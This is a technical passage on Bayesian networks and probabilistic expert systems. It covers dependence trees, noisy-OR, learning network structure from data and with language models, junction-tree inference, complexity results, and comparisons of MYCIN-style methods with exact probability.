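The best tree is naive Bayes, so it has the same error. Cheeseman's search began with the same two pairs in the same order, but it could then add the third pair because it allowed loops.

Chow and Liu tested trees on about 19,000 numerals handwritten by four stock clerks in a department store. A scanner reduced each numeral to 96 yes/no measurements. They used 6,947 numerals to build a separate tree for each of the ten digits, then tested the trees on the other 12,000 or so. The error rate was .417% with the trees, .901% when they treated the measurements as independent given the digit, and .829% when they linked each measurement to the one before it, regardless of how strongly the two were related. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the right links.

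A tree still can't represent a symptom that depends on two diseases, such as sneezing, which a cold or an allergy can cause. Vaughan and colleagues grouped dependence trees with MYCIN and PROSPECTOR as methods that make strong independence assumptions.

### What a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network lets a variable depend directly on several others. It consists of a graph and a small table for each variable. The graph has an arrow, or arc, from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Its table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

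The idea comes from a rule that holds for any joint distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

In this form nothing has been saved, because the last factor alone has a probability for each of 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. A network shortens each factor by keeping only the variable's parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = the product over all variables of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

This assumes that once we know the values of a variable's parents, the other variables earlier in the order provide no further information about it.

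*A Bayesian Method for the Induction of Probabilistic Networks from Data* (Cooper and Herskovits, 1992) gives a small example with arrows from x₁ to x₂ and from x₂ to x₃. If x₁ is present, x₂ is present with probability .8. If x₂ is present, x₃ is present with probability .9, and if x₂ is absent, with probability .15. The probability that x₃ is present given that x₁ is present is therefore .8 × .9 + .2 × .15 = .75. The network's tables don't list this figure, but they determine it and every other probability for the three variables.

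The tables also can't contradict one another. Henrion and colleagues point out that their product is always a complete and consistent joint distribution, whatever probabilities the expert enters. PROSPECTOR's designers had to patch their method because an expert's prior for a finding could conflict with the ratios attached to it. In a network, an expert never states the prior of a variable that has parents, because it follows from the probabilities in the tables.

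### Counting the numbers

A yes/no variable with k yes/no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. Twenty such variables with at most three parents each need at most 143 numbers. If the variables are ordered so that parents come before their children, the first three need at most 1, 2 and 4 numbers, and the other 17 need at most 8 each. The joint table needs 1,048,575. A twenty-first variable would add at most eight numbers to the network but double the size of the table.

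How many fewer numbers the network needs than the full joint table depends on how many parents each variable has. If each of the 20 variables has at most ten parents, the network needs at most 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 numbers. If every variable has all the earlier ones as parents, it needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575, as many as the full table.

The number of probabilities a network needs also depends on the order of the variables. Suppose a disease produces 19 symptoms that are independent given the disease. With arrows from the disease to the symptoms, the network needs 39 numbers. If the symptoms come first, each is associated with all the earlier ones because they share a cause, and the disease depends on all 19. The network may then need as many numbers as the joint table. An order that runs from causes to effects usually needs fewer arcs, and physicians also prefer to estimate probabilities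 in that direction.

In the running table, a network with arrows from c to both findings is naive Bayes. It has five numbers and gives .324. Adding an arrow from e1 to e2 gives e2 a table of four probabilities:

| | e1 false | e1 true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(e2), c false | .667 | .60 |
| P(e2), c true | .333 | .167 |

The network now gives the exact .25, but it needs seven numbers, as many as the full joint table. No network with unrestricted tables is equivalent to the log-linear model with six numbers, which linked e1 and e2 without a three-way interaction, because such a network includes every interaction between a variable and its parents.

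### Repairing double counting

Adding an arrow between findings can correct the double counting in naive Bayes. In the earlier example, listing one finding under two names raised the probability of a disease to .80 instead of .50. In a Bayesian network, the second name would have an arrow from the first and none from the disease. Once the first is known to be present, the second is certain, so including it leaves the probability at .50.

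When findings only partly overlap, e2 needs arrows from both the disease and e1. The table for e2 can then account for the overlap, and the earlier example gives the correct .60. This model needs two more numbers than naive Bayes.

If several findings overlap because they share a source, it is simpler to add the source as a variable. In Heckerman's example, three news outlets report deaths at Chernobyl, all based on one telephone interview. Suppose the person interviewed claims thousands of deaths with probability .75 if there were that many and .30 if there were not. Each outlet repeats the claim 90% of the time and never makes it otherwise. One report is enough to show that the interview contained the claim, which multiplies the odds of thousands of deaths by .75 / .30 = 2.5, and the other two reports add nothing. If the odds were even at first, the probability is now .71. Treating the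 reports as independent would multiply the odds by 2.5³ = 15.6 and give .94.

Charniak's left heart syndrome serves the same purpose for lung symptoms. Cooper and Herskovits describe how to score networks that contain an unrecorded variable, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of missing values.

### The noisy-OR rule

Some variables have many direct causes. A fever, for example, can come from dozens of diseases, and a table for thirty of them would need more than a billion rows. Henrion and colleagues describe a common remedy, the noisy-OR rule, which calculates the whole table from one number per cause.

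Let pᵢ be the probability that cause i, acting alone, produces the effect. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. If the causes fail independently, then

P(effect) = 1 − the product of (1 − pᵢ) over the causes that are present.

One can also add a "leak", the probability that the effect occurs for a reason outside the model. The leak behaves like a cause that is always present.

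Suppose a cold makes a person sneeze with probability .8, an allergy attack with probability .9, and all other causes together (the leak) with probability .05. Someone with both a cold and an allergy attack sneezes with probability 1 − .2 × .1 × .95 = .981. If colds and allergy attacks each affect 10% of people, independently, a person who sneezes has a cold with probability .404. If we then learn that the person has an allergy attack, the probability of a cold falls to .107, barely above the original .10.

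QMR-BN, a network for internal medicine, has about 4,000 findings and 40,000 links from diseases to findings, an average of ten diseases for each finding. (Henrion and colleagues give the average as about 80, which appears to be the number of findings for each disease.) Unrestricted tables would need at least 4,000 × 2¹⁰ numbers, or about four million. The noisy-OR rule needs about 44,000, one for each link and one leak probability for each finding.

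The rule assumes that causes neither strengthen nor block one another, which is not true in the running table. Suppose we treat e1 and e2 as possible causes of c being false. The probability of c is .80 with neither finding, .714 with e1 alone and .50 with e2 alone. For both findings, the rule gives .80 × (.714 / .80) × (.50 / .80) = .446, which is less accurate than the answer from any of the earlier methods. The two findings together are much stronger evidence against c than the rule implies.

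### Building a network with experts

Decision analysts usually start with the graph, because an expert who can't put a number on a dependence may still know whether it exists. The analyst can then use the graph to work out which probabilities to ask for. To obtain a probability without mentioning numbers, an analyst can show the expert a disk with a coloured sector and adjust the sector until a random spin seems as likely to land in it as the event is to happen. Henrion and colleagues warn that people tend to understate their uncertainty by choosing probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

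Analysts also check which probabilities affect the recommended decision. If an expert hesitates between .7 and .8, the analyst runs the model with both. Often the decision is the same, and no more precision is necessary. Heckerman also reduced the work by asking experts to group the diseases that affect a finding to a similar degree, then give one estimate for each group. Experts find it much easier to judge that two sets of probabilities are similar than to state either.

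ALARM is a Bayesian network for diagnosing problems with anaesthesia during surgery. It has 37 variables, made up of 8 problems, 16 findings and 13 intermediate variables. Each variable has two to four values, so the joint table would have at least 137 billion cells. According to Cooper and Herskovits, Beinlich built ALARM from the literature and from experience as an anaesthesiologist, spending about 10 hours on the graph and 20 on the probability tables.

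### Learning a network from records

Cooper and Herskovits developed a way to compare networks by how probable they are given a set of records. For each yes/no variable and each combination of its parents' values, one counts the cases in which the variable is true (a) and false (b). The contribution to the score is

a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

This is the probability of the observed sequence of cases, averaged over all possible values of the unknown probability. The score is the graph's prior probability multiplied by all the contributions.

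In one example with ten cases, x₃ could have either x₂ or x₁ as its parent. It is present in all five cases where x₂ is present and in one of the five where x₂ is absent, which gives a factor of 1/6 × 1/30 = 1/180. It is present in four of the five cases where x₁ is present and in two of the five where x₁ is absent, which gives 1/30 × 1/60 = 1/1,800. The rest of the network is the same, so x₂ is ten times as probable a parent as x₁.

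The score also penalizes unnecessary arrows, because each new parent divides the cases into smaller groups. If both graphs are equally probable beforehand, 1,000 patients in the proportions of the running table make the network with an arrow from e1 to e2 about 2,000 times as probable as naive Bayes. With 100 patients in the same proportions, naive Bayes is about three times as probable as that network.

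The number of possible networks grows too fast for a program to score them all. There are 25 for three variables, about 29,000 for five and 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Cooper and Herskovits therefore wrote a program, K2, that takes the variables in a given order and allows arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. It starts each variable with no parents, repeatedly adds the parent that raises the score most, and stops when no addition raises it.

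They tested K2 on artificial patients generated from ALARM, which has 46 arcs:

| Cases | Arcs missed | Arcs wrongly added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 33 |
| 500 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

K2 recovered almost the whole graph from 3,000 cases. In the worst case, learning an unrestricted joint table to within .10 would take about 14 trillion cases. But the test favoured K2, because Cooper and Herskovits took the variable order from ALARM itself, the records were complete, and the data came from a network with few arcs. The PC program, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, needed no order and still missed only three arcs and added two, using all 10,000 cases.

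### Asking language models

Recent work uses language models in place of experts to propose the graph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, gave models the names, descriptions and distributions of the variables and asked for a complete network in one answer. They then counted how many arcs they would have to add, remove or reverse to correct it.

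OpenAI's o3 reproduced Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease, without error. On ALARM it averaged 41.8 errors, only slightly fewer than the 46 that a graph with no arcs would have. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.2. Combining a language model with 100 cases gave 35.4 errors on ALARM, compared with 50 for a standard search that used only the cases.

Some of this success may come from memorisation, because the standard networks have been public for decades. Zhang and colleagues argue against this, since most results got worse when they withheld the variables' names or descriptions. But o3 still reproduced the Asia network perfectly from the names alone. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct well-known graphs and concluded that the models had probably memorised some of them.

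Results on three recently published networks were mixed. On one, DeepSeek-R1 made 5.2 errors, fewer than any method that used 100 cases. On another, about Covid, the best language model made 39.8 errors, while one conventional program using 100 cases made 29.

Language models can also supply the probabilities once the graph is fixed. In the tests by Nafar and colleagues, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than ordinary models. Nafar and colleagues also measured how well the resulting networks classified cases in nine data sets, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. With ten cases to estimate the tables, the average F1 was .63 from the data alone and .70 with GPT-4o's estimates added. With all the data, the figures were .71 and .72. (The graphs came from the full data in every test, so even the ten-case networks relied on more than ten cases.)

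*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked language models to estimate population statistics with uncertainty ranges. It likewise found no consistent benefit from more reasoning. Larger models were more accurate, but all performed poorly on specialised health data, the kind a medical expert system would need most.

Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, filled 99 table entries in an eight-variable network about consulting a doctor of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. For each entry, they questioned a panel of simulated respondents, each with its own persona, discarded the extreme answers and averaged the rest. They then generated artificial cases from the network and re-estimated its tables from those cases. Re-estimating the tables can't make the probabilities more accurate, because the artificial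 cases contain no information that wasn't already in the tables.

### The argument that probability needs too many numbers

Bayesian networks challenged an argument that had turned many researchers away from probability. In outline, it runs:

1. To reason consistently about n uncertain variables, a program needs a joint distribution over them.
2. For yes/no variables, that distribution consists of 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers.
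3. For a useful number of variables, neither records nor experts can supply so many.
4. Probability is therefore impractical for expert systems.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of the logical approach to artificial intelligence, objected in 1969 that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities is not ordinarily available. This objection applies however few entries a probability table has, since even a single probability may have no obvious source. They also saw no clear way to attach probabilities to statements about "all" or "some" things, a problem that having more numbers would not solve.

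Gorry's doubts carried weight because Gorry had built one of the first Bayesian diagnosis programs. Henrion and colleagues cite a 1973 paper of Gorry's for the view that decision theory was intractable and could not express the richness of human knowledge. They also cite its complaint that physicians do not reason in long products of probabilities, and so find it hard to put their expertise into such a program or to trust its conclusions.

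Shortliffe and Buchanan of the MYCIN group made a more limited claim. They objected to a full Bayesian treatment only because it was unworkable for a program like theirs, and they were right if that treatment meant an unrestricted joint table.

### The reply

The first three steps are true of an unrestricted distribution, but the conclusion follows only if someone has to supply its numbers one by one. A network with 143 numbers defines the full joint distribution that consistency requires, without anyone having to write out its 1,048,576 cells. A program can calculate the probability of any cell by multiplying twenty of the network's entries.

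Cheeseman gave an early version of this reply in 1985, without graphs. Cheeseman blamed the demand for vast amounts of data on the idea that a probability must be a frequency. On that view, a program needs data on earlier patients who had exactly the same symptoms. If a probability is instead a degree of belief based on the available evidence, a program can calculate it from less information by adding an assumption. Like Charniak, Cheeseman noted that non-probabilistic methods face the same shortage of information.

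Cheeseman recommended assuming maximum entropy, and claimed that conditional independence was the only consistent assumption to make when nothing is known about possible interactions. A year later, Dalkey published a counterexample showing that this claim is too strong, because maximum entropy can itself create a dependence when the constraints form a loop. Cheeseman argued more convincingly that the assumption should be treated as provisional, since any difference between its predictions and later observations reveals a missing dependence, which one can then add.

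Henrion defended probability along similar lines in 1986. Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* based the reply on networks, treating dependence as the basic judgement and adding numbers afterwards. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion addressed a related belief in a survey published the same year, which the 1991 article by Henrion and colleagues adapts. They called it a misconception that any Bayesian program must assume, as naive Bayes does, that diseases exclude one another and findings are conditionally independent. An expert can draw the dependences that seem real and omit the others, so naive Bayes and the full table are not the only options.

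Defenders of probability disagreed about where the numbers should come from. Cheeseman had seen experts give one probability and later a completely different one, and he preferred to learn expert systems directly from data. Henrion and colleagues thought that careful questioning and checks on which numbers mattered made expert judgement good enough. Neither reply fully answers McCarthy and Hayes's objection, because a network reduces the number of probabilities but still needs a source for each one.

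### When dependences are not sparse

The reply works only if the variables can be put in a workable order where each depends directly on few of the earlier ones, or on many in a regular way that a rule such as noisy-OR can describe. This depends on the subject being modeled, and probability theory does not guarantee it.

It is easy to invent a case where it fails. Suppose 19 switches are set at random, and a lamp lights when an odd number of them are on. Each switch on its own tells us nothing about the lamp, and neither do any 18 together, but all 19 determine it. Every pair of variables has zero mutual information, so Chow and Liu's method would find no links. An unrestricted table for the lamp would need 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rows. (Someone who knew the rule could state it in a sentence, but a program that had to learn the table from records would need examples of nearly every row.)

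Medicine is probably much less extreme. ALARM averages 1.2 parents per variable, and the Dutch cancer specialists' network needed about 1,000 numbers for 40 variables. But people built these networks knowing that each extra parent would at least double a table, so their sparseness partly reflects what was practical for the builders. Recovering ALARM from artificial patients generated by ALARM itself can't show whether real medical dependences are this sparse either. Cooper and Herskovits thought that a tight limit on the number of parents might be particularly hard to justify in practice, so K2 does not require one.

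A builder may also leave out arcs for dependences that are real but seem weak. The e1–e2 pair has the lowest mutual information in the running table, but omitting its arc changes the answer for a patient with both findings from .25 to .324.

Even when the dependences are sparse, a small network does not guarantee quick answers. The 143 numbers still define more than a million cells. A program that answered each question by adding up the relevant cells would need less storage and fewer estimates from experts, but it would save no computing time.

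## Getting answers out of a compact model

A log-linear model with a term for every pair of twenty yes/no variables has 210 free numbers. A program can find the relative weight of any cell by multiplying the factors that apply to it, but to turn that weight into a probability, it must divide by the total weight of all 1,048,576 cells. A Bayesian network avoids this step because the products of its table entries already add to 1.

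Both models require a long sum when a physician knows only some of the findings. With 3 of 19 findings known, the probability of c is a sum of 65,536 products divided by a sum of 131,072 products. Maximum-entropy fitting requires a sum of the same kind to check each constraint, so with all 190 pairs constrained, each round of fitting takes at least 190 long sums.

### Cheeseman's reordered sum

In 1983 Cheeseman found a way to shorten many of these sums. Goldman (1987), in *Efficient Methods for Calculating Maximum Entropy Distributions*, illustrates it with six yes/no variables, A to F, and a model with factors for the groups AB, ACD, DE and AEF. Apart from a constant, the total weight of the 64 cells is

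the sum over A, B, C, D, E and F of f(A, B) × g(A, C, D) × h(D, E) × k(A, E, F).

Each of the 64 products takes three multiplications. One more for the constant brings the total to 193.

The technique relies on the rule that xy + xz = x(y + z), which replaces two multiplications with one. Only g involves C, so the program can sum over C before multiplying by anything else. It then works outwards:

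1. Add g(A, C, D) over the two values of C. This leaves a table with four entries, one for each combination of A and D.
2. Multiply by h(D, E) and add over D. This takes eight multiplications and leaves a table for A and E.
3. Multiply by k(A, E, F) and add over F and then E. This takes another eight and leaves a table for A.
4. Multiply by f(A, B) and add over A and then B. This takes four, and the constant takes one more.

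The new order needs 21 multiplications instead of 193, and 17 additions instead of 63. No intermediate table has more than four entries. To answer a question about a particular patient, the program does the same calculation with the observed variables fixed at their observed values.

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose twenty binary variables form a chain, with one factor for each neighbouring pair. Computing every cell of the joint table takes about 19 million multiplications, while summing out the variables one at a time from one end of the chain to the other takes 72.

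### Why the order matters

Summing over a variable produces a table for all the other variables that share a factor with it. In the six-variable example, A shares a factor with every other variable. If the program started with A, its first intermediate table would have 32 entries, and most of the saving would disappear.

Naive Bayes shows the same effect on a larger scale. With 19 findings, a program that sums over the unobserved findings first never needs a table with more than two entries, one for c and one for "not c". If it summed over c first, it could need a table of 524,288 entries covering all 19 findings.

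Goldman and Rivest compared the choice of order to a problem in solving large systems of equations, where eliminating one unknown can link others that had no equation in common. Yannakakis proved in 1981 that the best order for that problem is hard to find, and Goldman and Rivest conjectured that the same was true of their problem. According to *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, Arnborg and colleagues proved in 1987 that finding the optimal order is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none so far, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

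In practice a program needs only a good order. A common rule of thumb is to remove the variable with the fewest neighbours, link those neighbours to one another, and repeat. But no order helps if every variable shares a factor with every other. In the all-pairs model of twenty variables, the first sum produces a table over the other 19, so Cheeseman's technique can hardly shorten the sums even though the model has only 210 numbers.

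### Tabulating extra groups

Goldman and Rivest's remedy for loops, adding constraints before anyone tabulates the data, also applies to the six-variable example. To find the loops, one repeatedly deletes any variable that belongs to only one group and any group that lies inside another. In the example, B, C and F disappear first. That leaves AD, DE and AE, which form a triangle, and the procedure stops. If the analyst also tabulates A, D and E together, the new group contains all three pairs, and everything disappears. The maximum-entropy table is then

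P(A, B) × P(A, C, D) × P(A, D, E) × P(A, E, F) / [P(A) × P(A, D) × P(A, E)].

Every term comes directly from the records, so the program doesn't have to fit anything. Goldman estimates that this method should be about ten times as fast as Cheeseman's when his would need ten rounds. The two methods are closely related, since each group that Goldman and Rivest add consists of the variables in one of Cheeseman's intermediate tables plus the variable he would be summing over. Cheeseman's tables are half the size of the added groups and exist only during the calculation, whereas the added groups have to be filled with data.

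In this example the table grows only from four cells, for D and E, to eight, for A, D and E. In a model with many overlapping groups, the tables can become too large to be practical. Goldman gives a rough guide that 100,000 records produce reasonable estimates for a table of about 1,000 cells but not for one of 1,000,000, which limits a group to about ten yes/no variables. Goldman and Rivest (1986) had already warned in *A Non-Iterative Maximum Entropy Algorithm* that there might not be enough data for the added groups. In 1987 Goldman did not yet know how large these groups would become in realistic problems.

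The additional data also change the model. In the running table, the only way to remove the loop from the all-pairs model is to tabulate all three variables together, which restores the full joint table and its exact value of .25. With twenty variables and all their pairs, removing the loops would again require the full table.

### Passing results between clusters

Kim and Pearl showed in 1983 how to answer questions quickly in a Bayesian network without loops, where at most one path joins any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each variable passes a summary of the evidence to its neighbours. With a separate processor for each variable, the time needed is proportional to the length of the longest path.

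Medical networks usually have loops. In 1988 Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published a method that handles them by grouping variables into overlapping clusters. Their motivation was MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders from electrical recordings. Lauritzen (2003), in *Local computation in junction trees*, sets out the steps:

1. Link any two parents that have a child in common, and drop the direction of all the arrows.
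2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Make a cluster of each largest possible group in which every variable is linked to every other. Arrange the clusters in a tree, so that if two clusters share a variable, every cluster on the path between them contains it too.
4. Assign each of the network's probability tables to a cluster that contains all its variables. Multiply together the tables assigned to the same cluster.

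To enter a finding, the program sets to zero every entry that contradicts it. It then passes messages between neighbouring clusters, first inwards to one chosen cluster and then outwards. A message is a small table for the variables that the two clusters share, obtained by summing over the rest. After one message has passed in each direction along every link of the tree, each cluster's table gives the joint probability of the evidence and each combination of values of the cluster's variables.

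The naive Bayes network for the running table has two clusters, one with c and e1 and the other with c and e2. Suppose a patient has both findings. In the first cluster, the entries with e1 present are .30 for c and .25 for "not c". These two numbers are the message to the second cluster, where e2 has probability .25 given c and .625 given "not c". Multiplying the message by these probabilities gives .30 × .25 = .075 for c and .25 × .625 = .156 for "not c". Their sum, .231, is the probability that a patient has both findings. The probability of c given both findings is .075 / .231 = .324, as before.

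The calculation is exact for the network, but .324 is the wrong answer for these patients. Frank Critchley warned about such misplaced confidence in the published discussion of the 1988 paper. Critchley counted 1,161 independent numbers in a version of MUNIN that covered a single muscle, and expected later networks to need 100,000 or more. Unreliable inputs would still produce answers such as .78653, which few users would think to question. Critchley feared that people would ask "will it compute?" instead of asking whether the model was sensible.

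Asia, a small network about lung disease, has eight yes/no variables, so its joint table has 256 cells. Smoking can cause both lung cancer and bronchitis, and both can lead to breathlessness, which creates a loop. Adding a link between lung cancer and bronchitis allows the variables to be grouped into six overlapping clusters, whose tables have 40 entries in total. *Junction Trees and Message Passing*, a chapter of lecture notes, counts the operations needed to answer one set of questions about lung cancer, given a patient's smoking, travel, X-ray and breathlessness. Multiplying out every combination takes 1,504 operations, while moving the sums inwards, as Cheeseman did, takes 240. Passing results between the clusters makes the same kind of saving, and one pair of passes gives the probabilities for every variable.

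Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method resembles Goldman and Rivest's, and Goldman proved that the two give the same formula if they form the same groups. Goldman and Rivest go back to the records to fill the larger tables, whereas Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter calculate the entries from the network's own probabilities. Larger clusters in the latter method therefore need more computing time but no more data, though the answers depend on the network's independence assumptions.

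The program can also use the same messages to find the single most probable combination of all the unobserved variables, by taking the largest entry at each step instead of the sum. *Propagation in Bayesian networks* describes the version used in HUGIN, a program for building and querying such networks.

### The largest cluster

The table for a cluster of w yes/no variables has 2ʷ entries, so the time and memory needed depend mainly on the size of the largest cluster. Twenty clusters of four variables have 320 entries in total, while one cluster of twenty has more than a million. Finding the links that keep the clusters smallest is also NP-hard, although Lauritzen notes that good practical methods exist.

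Large clusters can arise even if every variable has few parents. A network of 400 binary variables in a 20-by-20 grid, where each variable depends on the one above it and the one to its left, needs fewer than 1,600 numbers. But however the program adds links, at least one cluster will contain 21 or more variables, so its table will have at least two million entries.

The noisy-OR rule doesn't avoid the problem either. If ten diseases can cause a fever, the rule needs only eleven probabilities, one for each disease and one for the leak. But the first step of the method links all ten diseases to one another, so the fever and its causes form a cluster with at least 2,048 entries. To do better, a program has to exploit the form of the rule.

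F. P. Kelly, who opened the discussion of the 1988 paper, thought that the clusters might often be small enough, as they were in MUNIN, but asked what to do if they were not. Pearl suggested choosing a few variables that would break the loops if their values were known. The program solves the network once for each combination of those values and then combines the results. With ten yes/no variables, it has to solve the network 1,024 times.

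A. R. Thatcher proposed looking up past patients with the same findings instead of using a network. If each known finding halved a set of 100,000 records, four findings would leave about 6,250 matching patients, which is enough, but fifteen would leave only about three. The approach therefore works for questions with few findings but fails for those with many, where a model is most needed.

### The worst case

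In 1990 Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof turns logical puzzles into networks. Suppose three switches, x, y and z, must satisfy three conditions:

- x or y is on
- x is off or z is on
- y is off or z is off

In the network, each switch is on with probability .5, independently of the others. Each condition has a variable whose parents are the two switches it mentions, and a final variable is true if all three conditions hold. Two of the eight settings satisfy every condition, so the final variable has probability 2/8 = .25. If no setting satisfied them all, the probability would be zero.

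A program that could quickly calculate this probability in any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, including those with thousands of switches and conditions that mention three switches each. Limiting the number of parents each variable can have doesn't help, because intermediate variables can combine the conditions two at a time to produce the final variable.

The result concerns the hardest networks, and many useful ones are easy. Getting an answer from a tree of a thousand variables takes only a few thousand operations. But no single method is likely to work quickly on every network an expert might draw, even if the network's tables are all small.

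### What approximation can do

An approximate answer would often be good enough for a physician. The simplest way to get one is to generate imaginary patients from the network, starting with the variables that have no parents and drawing each value at random from the tables. With 10,000 imaginary patients, the share who have a disease is typically within half a percentage point of the true probability, regardless of the number of variables.

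Conditional probabilities are harder to estimate, because the program has to discard every imaginary patient whose findings differ from those of the real one. If the real patient's combination of findings has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 imaginary patients will probably include no match, and the program, like a hospital with too few records, will have no cases to estimate from.

Another method, which Kelly also credited to Pearl, holds the observed findings fixed and repeatedly redraws the other variables, so it discards no samples. But if two unobserved variables almost always agree, the program rarely changes either one while the other stays the same, so it can spend a very long time among similar combinations of values before reaching others that are just as probable.

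According to Huggins, Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard even to guarantee an answer within a fixed distance of the true conditional probability, or within a fixed percentage of it. The distance has to be less than .5, since a program that always answered .5 would never be off by more than that. Allowing the program to use random numbers and to fail occasionally doesn't help, unless a widely held belief about computation is false. Roth strengthened the result for percentage errors in 1996, showing that the problem is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle.

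In 1997 Dagum and Luby found that approximation is fast for a large class of networks, those in which no probability changes too drastically with the values of a variable's parents. If a symptom has probability .9 with a disease and .3 without it, the ratio is 3, which is small enough. Approximation can be slow when the ratio is enormous or infinite, because a network with probabilities at or near zero can encode a logical puzzle.

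Medical networks often include conditional probabilities of 0 or 1. In the Asia network, for example, one variable means "tuberculosis or lung cancer", and its parents determine it completely. Asia is small enough to solve exactly, but a large network with many such variables has no guarantee of a fast approximate answer.

Sampling can also help with fitting. *Fitting maximum-entropy models on large sample spaces* (Schofield, 2006) uses random samples to estimate the sums when there are too many combinations to add up. *MESA* (Paaß) describes a program that randomly changes a distribution until it fits the experts' rules as well as possible and has the highest entropy. Earlier versions stored an artificial sample of n patients, so every probability was a multiple of 1/n and the program's answers about rare findings were unreliable. The later version instead stores a small marginal table for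 each rule.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Findings may also be uncertain. In the earlier example, a physician gave e1 a probability of .70 and e2 .80. Vaughan and colleagues' method keeps the findings' original odds ratio of .714 and gives c a probability of .410. Treating the findings as independent gives .408.

With only two findings, one can solve for the answer directly instead of using iterative proportional fitting. Let x be the new probability that both are present. Then e1 occurs alone with probability .70 − x, e2 occurs alone with probability .80 − x, and neither occurs with probability x − .50. Keeping the odds ratio requires

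x(x − .50) / [(.70 − x)(.80 − x)] = .714.

This simplifies to x² + 2x − 1.4 = 0, so x = √2.4 − 1 = .549. If e1 and e2 were independent, x would be .70 × .80 = .56.

The weak association between the findings keeps the change in x to .011, but that is only part of the reason why the two answers are so close. The change also has little effect on c. Raising x by some amount makes "both" and "neither" more probable by that amount, and makes each finding on its own less probable by the same amount. The probability of c therefore changes by that amount multiplied by

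.25 + .80 − .714 − .50 = −.164.

Even the strongest possible dependence would make little difference. Given these two probabilities, x must be between .50 and .70, so the probability of c must be between .385 and .418.

The difference is large when the findings are strongly associated and their combined effect on the conclusion differs greatly from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the odds ratio is 81, each finding now has a probability of .50, and c has a probability of .90 if both are present and .10 otherwise. If we keep the odds ratio, the probability x that both are present is .45, so the probability of c is .10 + .80 × .45 = .46. If we treat the findings as independent, x is .25 and the probability of c is .30.

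The method assumes that .70 and .80 are the physician's final probabilities, given all the evidence. They could instead be the probabilities implied by each test alone. In that case, the first test multiplies the odds of e1 by 1.91, and the second multiplies the odds of e2 by 6. If the tests' errors are unrelated, applying both factors to the original table gives final probabilities of .671 for e1 and .792 for e2. These differ from .70 and .80 because each test also provides evidence about the other finding. The probability of c is then .420. In this example, misunderstanding the physician's figures causes a larger error than ignoring the dependence between the findings.

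Evidence given as such factors is also easier to use in a network. The program multiplies the entries of one cluster by the factor, instead of setting some of them to zero, and passes messages as usual. If the physician instead gives final probabilities for several findings, adjusting the network to match one disturbs the others, so the program has to repeat the adjustments until all the probabilities match.

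Vaughan and colleagues' method needs a table of 2ᵏ cells for k uncertain findings. They expected k to be small, because most findings would be either known for certain or not investigated. With three uncertain findings, the table has eight cells, and the method must preserve four odds ratios, one for each pair and one for all three.

The program first has to compute this smaller table from the full model by summing over all the other variables, which can create new associations. In the naive Bayes version of the running table, e1 and e2 have an odds ratio of 1 within each value of c, but 1.21 after summing over c. The smaller table may therefore need an interaction between every pair of uncertain findings, even if the full model has none.

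## How the shortcuts compared with exact probability in tests

In the mid-1980s some researchers thought the choice among these methods hardly mattered in practice. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, listed this belief among the common objections to probability and called for systematic comparisons to test it. Several groups then ran such comparisons, first on small artificial problems and later on real diagnoses.

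One can judge a method by how close its probabilities are to the exact ones, whether it ranks the possible conclusions correctly, or whether it leads to the right decision. In the running table, naive Bayes gives a patient with both findings a .324 probability of c, while the exact figure is .25. Despite this sizeable error, naive Bayes still ranks "not c" above c, so a physician who acts on the more probable conclusion would make the same decision with either number. An error of only .02 can reverse the order if a method estimates .51 for a true probability of .49.

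### Wise's rule sets

Wise (1986), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, tested six methods on 36 small problems of one to twelve rules each. The rules alone did not determine a joint table, so Wise filled one in by maximum entropy. When new evidence came in, Wise took the correct answer from the table that fitted the evidence and was otherwise closest to the old table, a procedure called minimum cross-entropy. The tests covered every combination of input probabilities near .05, .35, .65 and .95. A method scored 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if its squared error was what random guessing would produce, and −1 for the largest possible error.

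| Method | Score on its worst problem |
| --- | --- |
| Conditional independence | .643 |
| MYCIN | .517 |
| MYCIN, modified to respond when a rule's premise becomes less likely | .011 |

The other three methods did no better than random guessing on at least one problem. (Wise writes in the summary that MYCIN was sometimes worse than random too, but the reported scores do not show this.)

MYCIN did poorly partly because its rule for "and" takes the smallest certainty factor among the conditions and ignores the rest. Suppose a rule has two independent conditions. One has a prior probability of .95, and nobody has checked it. The other is rare, and a test has just confirmed it. The unchecked condition has a certainty factor of 0, so MYCIN leaves the pair at its tiny prior probability, although the probability that both hold is now .95.

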